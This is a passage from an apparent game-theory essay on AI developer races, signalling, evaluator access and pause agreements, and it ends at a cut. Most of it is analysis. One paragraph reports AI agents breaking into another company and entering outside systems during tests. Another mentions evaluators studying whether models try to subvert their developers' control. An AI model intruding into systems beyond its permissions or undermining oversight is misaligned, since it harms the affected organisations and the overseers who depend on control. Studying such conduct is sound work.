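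Costs that depend on later conduct are also more efficient than sunk costs in the two-developer game. Suppose A posts a bond of 1.3 that it loses only if it rushes. If B is careful, a low type then earns 7 from care and 6.2 from rushing. If B rushes, it earns 2.5 from care and 2.45 from rushing. Care is therefore dominant even at θ = 3, so B can take care without knowing A's type. The low type ends with 7 instead of 3.75, and nobody forfeits the bond. A sunk cost has to exceed 3.75 to keep the low type from copying the high type, and the high type has to pay it. But the bond works only if an outsider can tell that A has rushed and can collect the money.

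The successful cases in *Demonstrating Restraint* also depend on what B believes after an unexpected act. Both types of A send the signal because B would expect a silent state to exploit its power and would attack it. Patell and Guest assume this response to silence. D1 supports it, since an aggressive A would gain from silence if B were likely enough to hold back, while a restrained A could at best break even. But the equilibrium collapses if there is also a rare type of state that never threatens anyone and, out of habit, never makes such promises. If everyone else signals, B infers by Bayes' rule that a silent state is harmless and holds back, so an aggressive A prefers to stay silent.

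Patell and Guest are more concerned about two practical weaknesses. One is that the gains from overwhelming power could far exceed any penalty that looks large today, so a politically acceptable m would fall short of V. The other is that a state's type can change between the promise and the moment of temptation, as leaders change or develop new aims. They calculate that if a restrained A turns aggressive with probability p, B should hold back only when p is at most c divided by B's loss from exploitation. With a loss of 1 from war and 10 from exploitation, the limit is 10 per cent. This condition applies to a signal that works by revealing A's type. If m is large enough to restrain an aggressive A too, a change of type does no harm unless the temptation also grows beyond m.

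They describe the case in which B is sure that A will gain power as the most demanding. B needs less reassurance when it doubts that A will gain that power or would abuse it. AI companies differ from the states they describe in other ways. For example, a rival laboratory cannot start a preventive war, and a company that breaks its word can still be sued or lose customers.

### The accord: an act that suited everyone

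The same reasoning gives a rough test for an actual signal. If B thinks it 20 per cent likely that A has θ = 6, the odds are 1 to 4. Assuming that the high type would take care, B needs odds of at least 1 to 2 before care is worthwhile. The signal therefore justifies care only if a high type is at least twice as likely as a low type to send it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement without penalties, does not seem to meet this standard. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A company with θ = 3 had as much reason to welcome that approach as one with θ = 6. If every type signs, Bayes' rule leaves B's odds at 1 to 4.

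Refusing to sign would have been unexpected and ambiguous. A company might have refused because it did not want an auditor, or because it thought the accord was too weak.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. A reckless developer could easily meet the first deadline if it could choose an undemanding auditor.

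### The evaluator pledges: the terms matter more than the price

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Such access can be expensive, expose trade secrets and embarrass the company. Any developer faces the expense and the risk to trade secrets, whatever its θ. Embarrassment mainly affects a developer with something to hide, so it is the closest of the three to the bond that A loses only if it rushes. Observers can therefore infer more about a developer's type from how much an evaluator can see and publish than from how much the company spends.

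The most visible spending on safety is the least informative signal of concern for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An expected investment may never be made, and a company may want the capacity whether or not it cares about safety. The two firms had also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

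Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, exposes the company to more scrutiny than its arrangements with other evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, needs approval to publish.

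OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people studying for four months whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

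In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, no standards for such work exist yet, and it expects to deepen the relationships.

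The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also quotes terms that leave OpenAI partly exposed to unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

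By December, both companies had given evaluators access, and Anthropic had come closer to what it promised. A developer with θ = 3 would prefer OpenAI's terms, since it could keep the evaluators away from most conversations. Accepting Anthropic's terms is therefore better evidence of a high θ. Whether a high type is twice as likely to accept them is a matter of judgement. Both companies chose their own evaluators, and CNA reports that both had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

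Both companies also had reasons other than reassuring a rival to admit evaluators. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the week of the company's announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the accord. The type that buys a safeguard for publicity had a probability of only 1 per cent in the example, but it is more plausible here. For the same reason, a rival that admits no evaluators may have had less to explain.

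The evaluators could still change developers' conduct without revealing anyone's type if they exposed rushing and thereby made it harmful to the developer. However, they are examining models, monitoring and safeguards rather than whether a company is holding back its pace. In the two-developer game, an adverse report would deter a developer with θ = 3 from rushing only if the resulting loss of customers, staff or political goodwill exceeded its gain from rushing, which is 0.5 against a careful rival and 1.25 against one that rushes.

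## Refining races that unfold over time

A pledge or an evaluator's report is useful only if rivals can react to it later, but the two-developer game ends after each developer has made one choice. In a longer race, a laboratory can change its speed at any date, so its strategy is a plan for every situation it might meet. Such a plan can include threats to act a certain way in situations that never arise, and two refinements restrict which threats it can include.

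### Credible threats and forgotten grudges

Subgame perfection requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that the plans never reach. It removes threats that a player would not carry out, such as B's plan at θ = 6 to rush after A had taken care.

Markov perfection also requires each player's plan to depend only on the current state, meaning the facts that still affect payoffs. Suppose two developers with θ = 3 play the two-developer game repeatedly, each time with some chance of another round. Both plan to take care until somebody rushes, and then to rush forever. A developer that rushes first gains 0.5 at once and loses 3.25 in every later round, so the plan is subgame perfect if the chance of another round is at least 13 per cent. Markov perfection rules out this plan and leaves only constant rushing, because past rushes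 don't affect current payoffs.

Whether the Markov restriction rules out this plan depends on the exact payoffs. If having rushed once raised the payoff from rushing again even slightly, the state would have to include whether anyone had rushed, and the restriction would allow the plan. An analyst who is unsure of the payoffs should therefore check which conclusions hold without the restriction.

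### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh use both refinements. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. The hazard, or probability of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up with the leading firm's capability.

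A firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βA′), so its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance by the same amount. They discount future profits at rate r.

In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed in every situation. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may race for a time before waiting for the other firm. Tied firms below the safety threshold race up to it and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they keep racing.

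The hazard can grow as a race moves further from safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. Their example sets α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The table shows payoffs from the threshold, per unit of current profit. The fourth column assumes that the leader's advantage never runs out.

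| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival always races | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 here, which is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. Either firm can secure at least the joint-racing payoff by racing, because it then sets the frontier and faces the same danger as in a joint race, and its profits are at least as high whatever its rival does. So no Markov perfect equilibrium keeps tied firms on the threshold forever.

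The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which equals 1 here. Suppose a firm has a lead, is exactly at the threshold and faces a rival that always races. If the firm paces, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it just as much as before, but it avoids all danger until the rival catches up. When the effective hazard is above 1, the firm does better by pacing, so the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium.

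The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, which measures how much the rival's extra progress hurts. A firm loses less from a slowdown if its rival matches it. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this at an effective hazard of 0.9 with a firm that leads by 0.1. If the firm paces until its rival catches up and both then race, it gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once. If both instead pace after the rival catches up, the firm gets about 0.370.

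Above the upper cutoff, the argument against racing applies only when one firm leads. At a tie, a firm that slows alone loses profit without reducing the danger, because its rival then sets the frontier. Two tied firms that always race are therefore in Nash equilibrium however high the hazard is. Markov perfection rules out their plans because they would also make a leading firm race when it would do better to slow down.

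### How precisely the hazard must be known

An analyst who knows only that the effective hazard lies between 0.4 and 1.1 cannot exclude any of the three regimes. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, that interval allows the hazard at a given distance to vary by a factor of about four. In his model of competing laboratories, Gan tried 75 and 25 per cent chances of catastrophe, which imply cumulative hazards that differ by a factor of nearly five.

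The analyst also needs to know how far past the safety threshold the firms already are. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, tied firms following the pacing profile pause only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold, a distance that racing firms cover in 0.12 units of time. From further away they race forever, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and would still be in danger while they waited. The analyst therefore could not tell from observing a race which of the two equilibria the firms were playing.

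Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a constant hazard of 0.9 now rules out the racing profile. Greater patience never makes pacing harder to sustain, and it makes pacing easier when the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above safety, the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

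Because the firms count only their own lost profits, the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 are too high for developers that also count social losses. The size of the error depends on how much those developers care about safety, which is unmeasured and which θ also depends on.

### Without the Markov restriction

Subgame perfection alone allows firms to punish past conduct. This does not affect when permanent pacing is possible, at least if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing is then a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when it gives both firms at least as high a payoff as racing, which yields the same lower cutoff as before. The firms can sustain it by threatening to race forever if either one departs from it. The threat is credible because racing is a best response to a rival that always races.

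Predictions of racing are less secure. Below the lower cutoff, every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie at the threshold leads to perpetual racing if r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example this sum must exceed 5, so the result does not apply at r = 3, though it would at r = 5. At r = 3 permanent pacing is impossible, but the theorem does not rule out other arrangements that depend on past conduct.

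Fudenberg and Koh also bound the probability of disaster by any given date across all subgame-perfect equilibria. They start from a minimum payoff that each firm can guarantee itself. If one firm pauses, the other still has an incentive to avoid disaster because it wants to protect its own profits, and this protects the first firm too. Each firm is therefore guaranteed a minimum payoff at later points in the game, and using that payoff in the same argument at earlier points can raise the guarantee. An equilibrium with too high a probability of disaster would give a firm less than its guaranteed payoff, so it cannot exist.

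The bound requires r above α and g above 1/2, conditions the example narrowly fails to meet. The bound can also be weak. With g = 0.9, a constant hazard and the other values unchanged, the guarantee exceeds the payoff from racing only when the hazard is above about 14. Markov perfection rules out the racing profile once the hazard passes 0.2, but between 0.2 and about 14 the bound does not rule out perpetual racing from a tie.

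Selecting the equilibrium with the highest payoffs for the firms would not always give the safe outcome either. When the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, and r plus the hazard is below α, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing. Both earn more than they would from pacing, even though racing puts them at risk of disaster.

### When progress is hidden

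So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh also consider AI models that stay internal for a fixed time L before deployment. Until then, a model earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race for L units of time before its rival reacts, and it keeps the resulting lead of (1 − g)L if both race afterwards.

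When the hazard is between the two cutoffs and stays below the upper one, pacing is possible only if the lag is no longer than a limit L*. In the example with a constant hazard, L* is about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. A racing firm's own progress would multiply its profit by about 1.2 in 0.09 units of time and by about 3.4 in 0.61 units. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag. Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard.

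Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking internal research. This would work only if rivals learned how capable a laboratory's unreleased models are. A report that only judged the laboratory's safeguards adequate would leave L unchanged. Visibility would also do little about a firm that never intended to slow down, a possibility they consider in *Racing to Ruin*.

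### A shared disaster that deters nobody

A higher hazard favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster makes no difference. Two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence, worth V, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe. Otherwise both players lose D, whichever of them deployed it. If the first to deploy takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

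- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

As in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the loss from disaster cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever πV exceeds I. For example, if π is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 10, a player would rather lead than follow once V is above 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 12. Tan calls the interval between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises its upper end to 22 and leaves the lower end at 2. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state can avoid the war by not striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

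The comparison between leading and following omits the case in which neither player deploys. At V = 6, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5, but each would get zero if neither ever deployed. A player should then deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to deploy. This threshold rises to 80 per cent when D is 20 and to 96 per cent when D is 100, so a larger disaster does deter a player that is unsure whether its rival will deploy.

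Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium once the loss from misalignment exceeds the gain from moving first.

Subgame perfection can justify Tan's assumption if both players expect V to keep rising. Suppose they plan to wait until V reaches 12. At that point each would want to lead, and whoever came second would get −5. Just before then, a player would rather deploy at a small expected loss than risk coming second. Its rival knows this and would deploy slightly earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to V = 2, where leading and following both give −5. But this argument works only if the players expect to reach the end point. With D = 100, deployment becomes worthwhile only at V = 102, and if the players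 doubt that V will get that high, the argument need not rule out waiting.

The loss from disaster also stops cancelling out if the players think their systems differ in safety. Suppose a player gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 per cent. With D = 10, it would rather lead than follow at any positive V. If it instead gives its rival's system a 60 per cent chance, it prefers to follow until V reaches 4. Tan analyses the first case, in which players that trust themselves more than their rivals race harder as D grows. The result that disaster has no effect is another knife-edge one, since it requires both systems to be exactly equally safe.

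Tan proposes two ways to delay deployment by changing the payoffs. In the example, making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for 20 or giving the follower 45 per cent of the prize would raise the threshold from 2 to 22, the level at which deployment is worthwhile when both players' losses count. He concedes that nobody could post collateral on that scale against a global disaster.

### A threat to restart

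*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that agree to pause and monitor each other. If one secretly advances, the other can restart its own programme if it finds out in time. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances and the other never responds, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement depends on the threat to restart.

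The threat is credible because a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting, so monitoring need not be very reliable. With a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery, a secret advance is worth 2.5 on average, no more than compliance. A country that broke the agreement anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

The agreement becomes harder to sustain as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up with the paused leader sooner. In Gan's calibration, catching up takes 12 months for a programme that starts when the pause begins and 5.74 months for one that starts two years later. The countries need more monitoring as this time shrinks, and after month 18.9 the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost twice as much, they could not sustain an agreement even at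 the start. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so the countries may race even when they could sustain an agreement.

The credibility of the threat to restart the race depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. Gan's example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If that chance exceeds about 53 per cent and his other numbers stay the same, restarting is no longer worthwhile, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. The technological scenario behind his calibration implies a chance of 80 per cent. The threat then becomes credible only after 6.1 months of pause, when safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement is sustainable only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version with a 28 per cent chance, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement is sustainable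 only until month 0.1.

The value of survival has a similarly uneven effect. Gan sets it at 1 for each country, separate from the 4 he assigns to strategic control, and says that neither number is based on evidence. His formulas give three ranges if this value changes for both countries and nothing else does. Below 3, the threat to restart is credible. Between 3 and 8, each country still gains from a breach, but its rival would rather wait than respond. The agreement then fails, and probably one country advances while the other stays paused. Above 8, each country prefers to pause whatever the other does, so the agreement is unnecessary. In the two-developer game, a higher θ always favours care because neither developer relies on threatening to race.

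## When a rival may never stop

Tan's argument that players would deploy earlier and earlier uses backward induction, which reasons from the end of a game to its beginning. So does the prediction that two developers with θ = 3 will rush in every round of a race with a known end. What players do at each point depends on what they expect to happen next, so a small doubt about how a rival would behave near the end can change play throughout the game.

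### How a rare type changes a long game

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies Selten's puzzle about a monopolist facing possible entrants in one market after another. Suppose an entrant gets 0 if it stays out, 0.5 if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and −0.5 if it enters and the monopolist fights. The monopolist gets more than 1 if the entrant stays out, 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights. In the last market, the monopolist has no later entrants to deter, so it would give way, and the entrant comes in. Fighting in the previous market would therefore not deter the last entrant, and the same reasoning applies back to the first market. Yet economists had long supposed that such a firm would fight early entrants to deter later ones.

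Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should assign their own subjective probabilities to every later move. Kreps and Wilson modelled this doubt as a small probability that the monopolist enjoys fighting. In their equilibrium, an entrant with n markets left, including its own, stays out if this probability is above 1/2ⁿ. A starting probability of 10 per cent is above the threshold with four markets left (1/16) but below it with three (1/8), so the first 97 of a hundred entrants stay out. If the probability starts at 0.1 per cent, the first 91 still do.

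An ordinary monopolist would fight in the early markets because giving way once would reveal that it is ordinary. Near the end it fights only some of the time. With three markets left, it fights an entrant with probability 1/3, and a fight raises the probability entrants assign to its being the unusual type from 10 to 25 per cent. The equilibrium also depends on what entrants would conclude if the monopolist gave way early. Bayes' rule does not determine that conclusion, because neither type gives way early in equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson assume that entrants would take giving way early as proof that the monopolist is ordinary, and point out that the equilibrium would fail under some other beliefs.

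In the same year Kreps and Wilson, with Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, used this kind of doubt to explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed how general the effect is in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Their simplest construction works in the two-developer game at θ = 3. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance of being a type that takes care until somebody rushes, then rushes in every round after that. With n rounds left, an ordinary developer that rushes gets at most 7.5 now and 3.75 in every later round. If it copies the unusual type instead, it gets 7 a round against a rival of that type. Against an ordinary rival it gets, at worst, 2.5 once and 3.75 a round afterwards. Copying is better when 0.01 × (3.25n + 1.25) is at least 5, which holds when 154 or more rounds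 are left. A race of 1,000 rounds therefore has an equilibrium in which two ordinary developers take care for at least the first 847.

A different rare type would support different behaviour. Suppose the rare types expect A to rush in 70 per cent of rounds and B always to take care, and they rush in every round after any departure from this pattern. In a long enough race, ordinary developers follow the pattern in nearly every round, although it gives A an average payoff of 7.35 and B only 3.85. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, in a two-player game, a suitable rare type can support almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure alone, which is 3.75 here. This holds however improbable the type is, provided the game is long enough.

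A forecast of constant rushing at θ = 3 therefore depends on how long the race is and on which unusual types the developers have in mind. The structure theorem supports a similar conclusion, using remote beliefs instead of long horizons. Kreps and Wilson get a sharp prediction because they choose one type, a monopolist that enjoys fighting. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that an analyst can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible the type behind it is. It is easy to imagine an AI developer that would race whatever its rivals did.

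### Two firms that can stop only once

Asked at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is hard when both sides want it.

In the model, each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. They keep earning profits from what they have built. Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational.

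A firm deciding whether to continue compares the hazard with the rate at which its own progress raises its profit. Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling as the first technology level at which, if two firms are tied and the rival stands still, the hazard is at least as large as that rate. From the ceiling onward, a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too, so either firm can end the race there by stopping. Continuing cannot give a firm a higher payoff, because it adds danger and a rival that also continues takes away profit. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the frontier therefore stops at or below the ceiling.

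It also reaches a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. In this model, a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional return to a firm's own progress, so the last firm still racing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two bounds can be close. They are 0.511 and 0.588 in an example where two firms compete on quantity and better technology lowers their costs.

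In the profit function from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard λ is constant and above α, the ceiling is zero and both firms stop immediately in every equilibrium. The coordination problem disappears because stopping is visible and final, and a firm's best reply to its rival stopping is to stop too.

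### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, with news arriving at rate ω and an average delay of 1/ω. Fudenberg and Koh's example uses a discount rate r of 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. While anyone races, disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. The table gives the value of each course of play, per unit of current profit, when the average delay is two units (ω = 0.5).

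| Course of play | Value | At ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.176 |
| Stop, while the rival never stops | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.741 |
| Stop first, and the rival stops on hearing of it | (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω) | 3.243 |
| Race on after the rival has stopped, until the news arrives | (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω) | 5.455 |
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |

The denominators reflect how fast profit grows or shrinks. When both firms race, profit grows at α − β, which partly offsets discounting and the hazard. When one firm has stopped, its profit no longer grows and shrinks at rate β while its rival races. ω/r is the chance per unit of time that news arrives, multiplied by the value of safety once it does.

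Stopping first is worth more than racing forever when ω is above rα/(λ − α + β), which is 1/15 here. Below that rate, racing forever is an equilibrium even though both firms are known to be rational, and so is stopping together. Above it, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though each would prefer to stop second and may hold out for a while.

The average delay is 15 units and disaster takes one, so a firm that stopped first would have only a one-in-sixteen chance that its rival heard before the disaster. Even that chance is enough, because safety is worth 10 and racing 1.176. The example therefore describes firms with a great deal to gain from stopping.

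Fudenberg and Koh also bound how far the firms overshoot the ceiling in a wider class of games. The bound holds only if news arrives much faster. With these numbers, ω must exceed about 18, and at ω = 100 the expected overshoot is at most 0.18 units.

### How much trust stopping requires

Each firm is now rational with probability p and otherwise never stops, a type Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy". The types are independent, and p is common knowledge. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the ordinary monopolist gains from being mistaken for the unusual type because entrants then stay away. Here, a firm would gain nothing from a reputation for never stopping, because its rival would respond by racing.

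Rational firms can stop in two ways. One firm can go first and hope that its rival follows. If the rival is rational this is worth 3.243, and otherwise 0.741. It is better than racing forever when

3.243p + 0.741(1 − p) ≥ 1.176,

or when p is at least 17.4 per cent.

The other way is for rational firms to stop at the same moment, without waiting for news. Stopping is then worth 10 against a rational rival and 0.741 against a never-stopping one. The temptation is to keep racing until news confirms that the rival has stopped, which is worth 5.455 and 1.176 respectively. Stopping is better when

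10p + 0.741(1 − p) ≥ 5.455p + 1.176(1 − p),

or when p is at least 8.7 per cent. Stopping together requires less trust than going first, since a rational rival does not need to hear anything before it stops.

These calculations agree with the paper's thresholds, which are odds of about 0.096 and 0.211. The example violates Fudenberg and Koh's condition that r exceed α − β, but this appears harmless. All the values remain finite because the hazard is larger than α, and the proof does not seem to use the condition.

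Their Proposition 9 describes what happens on either side of the thresholds.

**When p is below 8.7 per cent, rational firms never stop in any equilibrium.** A firm that has heard nothing faces a rival that will never stop, has already stopped, or is rational and still racing. Waiting for news instead of stopping gains the firm 0.436 if the rival will never stop, and loses it at most 4.545 on average if the rival is rational. The second figure takes into account that the firm would probably have learned of an old stop by now. When p is this low, the gain outweighs the loss whatever plan the rational rival follows.

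When p is between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. If nobody is expected to stop, firms learn nothing from a rival's silence, so p does not change and stopping first remains a bad gamble. If rational firms are expected to stop now, stopping is worthwhile.

**Above 17.4 per cent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, although rational firms may still fail to stop.** The chance that two rational firms never stop is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds, 0.211, to the actual odds, p/(1 − p). If one firm's chance of never stopping on its own were above this ratio, the other would always think it likely enough that its rival was rational and still racing, and so would eventually stop first. Therefore, either one firm is certain to stop, or each firm's chance of never stopping is at most the ratio, and multiplying the two chances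 gives the squared bound.

| Probability that a firm is rational | Chance that two rational firms never stop | Chance that at least one firm is a never-stopping type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | At most 71% | 96% |
| 50% | At most 4.4% | 75% |
| 90% | At most 0.05% | 19% |

A firm that never stops makes disaster certain in this example, because the hazard continues for as long as it races. At p = 90 per cent, two rational firms almost certainly stop if they meet, but there is still a 19 per cent chance that at least one firm never will. Better coordination cannot reduce that part of the risk.

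The lower threshold is also high, since a firm can still stop when it is 91 per cent sure that its rival never will. In the two-developer game, a developer with so little trust in its rival would take care only if its θ were at least 7.4. In reputation models, a very rare type can transform a long game, but with these numbers a never-stopping type rules out stopping only when it is the usual type.

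The upper threshold depends less on beliefs about beliefs than most predictions from coordination games do. A rational firm that learns that its rival has stopped will stop too, whatever it thinks of that rival. A firm with p above 17.4 per cent would therefore rather stop first than race forever, even if it suspects that its rival distrusts it. Stopping together, by contrast, requires both firms to expect it at the same moment.

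### Why faster news can stop firms from stopping

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also reduces the loss from continuing to race until the rival's stop is confirmed, which undermines stopping together. The thresholds for stopping first and stopping together therefore move in opposite directions.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to go first | If p is 8.3% |
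|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 23.8% | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Every equilibrium races forever |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Every equilibrium races forever |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Racing forever is not an equilibrium |
| None | No doubt at all | 4.7% | Racing forever is not an equilibrium |

At p = 8.3 per cent, shortening the delay from three units to two removes the equilibrium in which rational firms stop. Shortening it to half a unit makes stopping possible again, but one firm has to stop first. Even then, the bound allows an 89 per cent chance that two rational firms never stop, which falls to 30 per cent with instant news.

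This reversal occurs only when p is between about 7 and 12 per cent. At higher levels of trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before waiting for confirmation becomes too tempting. At lower levels, stopping together was never possible, so faster news can only help. So an evaluator that reported pauses faster could do harm only among firms that already thought each other very unlikely to stop.

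### What the result assumes

The model does not explain why some firms never stop, or how common they are. The choice of types matters, as it does in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem. At p = 12 per cent and ω = 0.5, stopping and racing are both equilibria. Suppose that 3 of the other 88 percentage points belong to firms that stop at once whatever their rivals do. If a rational firm expects its rational rival to race until news arrives, it now gets 1.319 by stopping and 1.305 by waiting for news itself, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. An analyst who includes only never-stopping types, because they seem more alarming, would miss this effect.

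The environment is also stationary, so the danger and the firms' choice are the same at every date. This simplifies the algebra but leaves out a period when racing is still fairly safe and firms might learn about each other from smaller decisions. If those decisions revealed which firms were rational, p would be close to 0 or 1 by the time stopping mattered.

The assumption that the danger ends when everybody stops matters more. Fudenberg and Koh consider the alternative, in which the hazard stays at the highest level reached. A firm stops only when further progress would raise the hazard enough. In the stationary example, progress never raises the hazard, so stopping achieves nothing and every firm races. They also find that a uniformly higher hazard prolongs such a race, because firms that are unlikely to survive have little to lose. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the danger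 comes from developing more advanced systems or from having them.

A real pause, like Anthropic's postponement, can be temporary. If firms can restart, the ceiling no longer holds, and Fudenberg and Koh say that threats to resume could then support either a longer race or an earlier stop. Pausing first would also be less risky, since a firm could resume if its rival did not follow. But the rival would have less reason to treat the pause as a commitment.

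### A never-stopping type with ordinary motives

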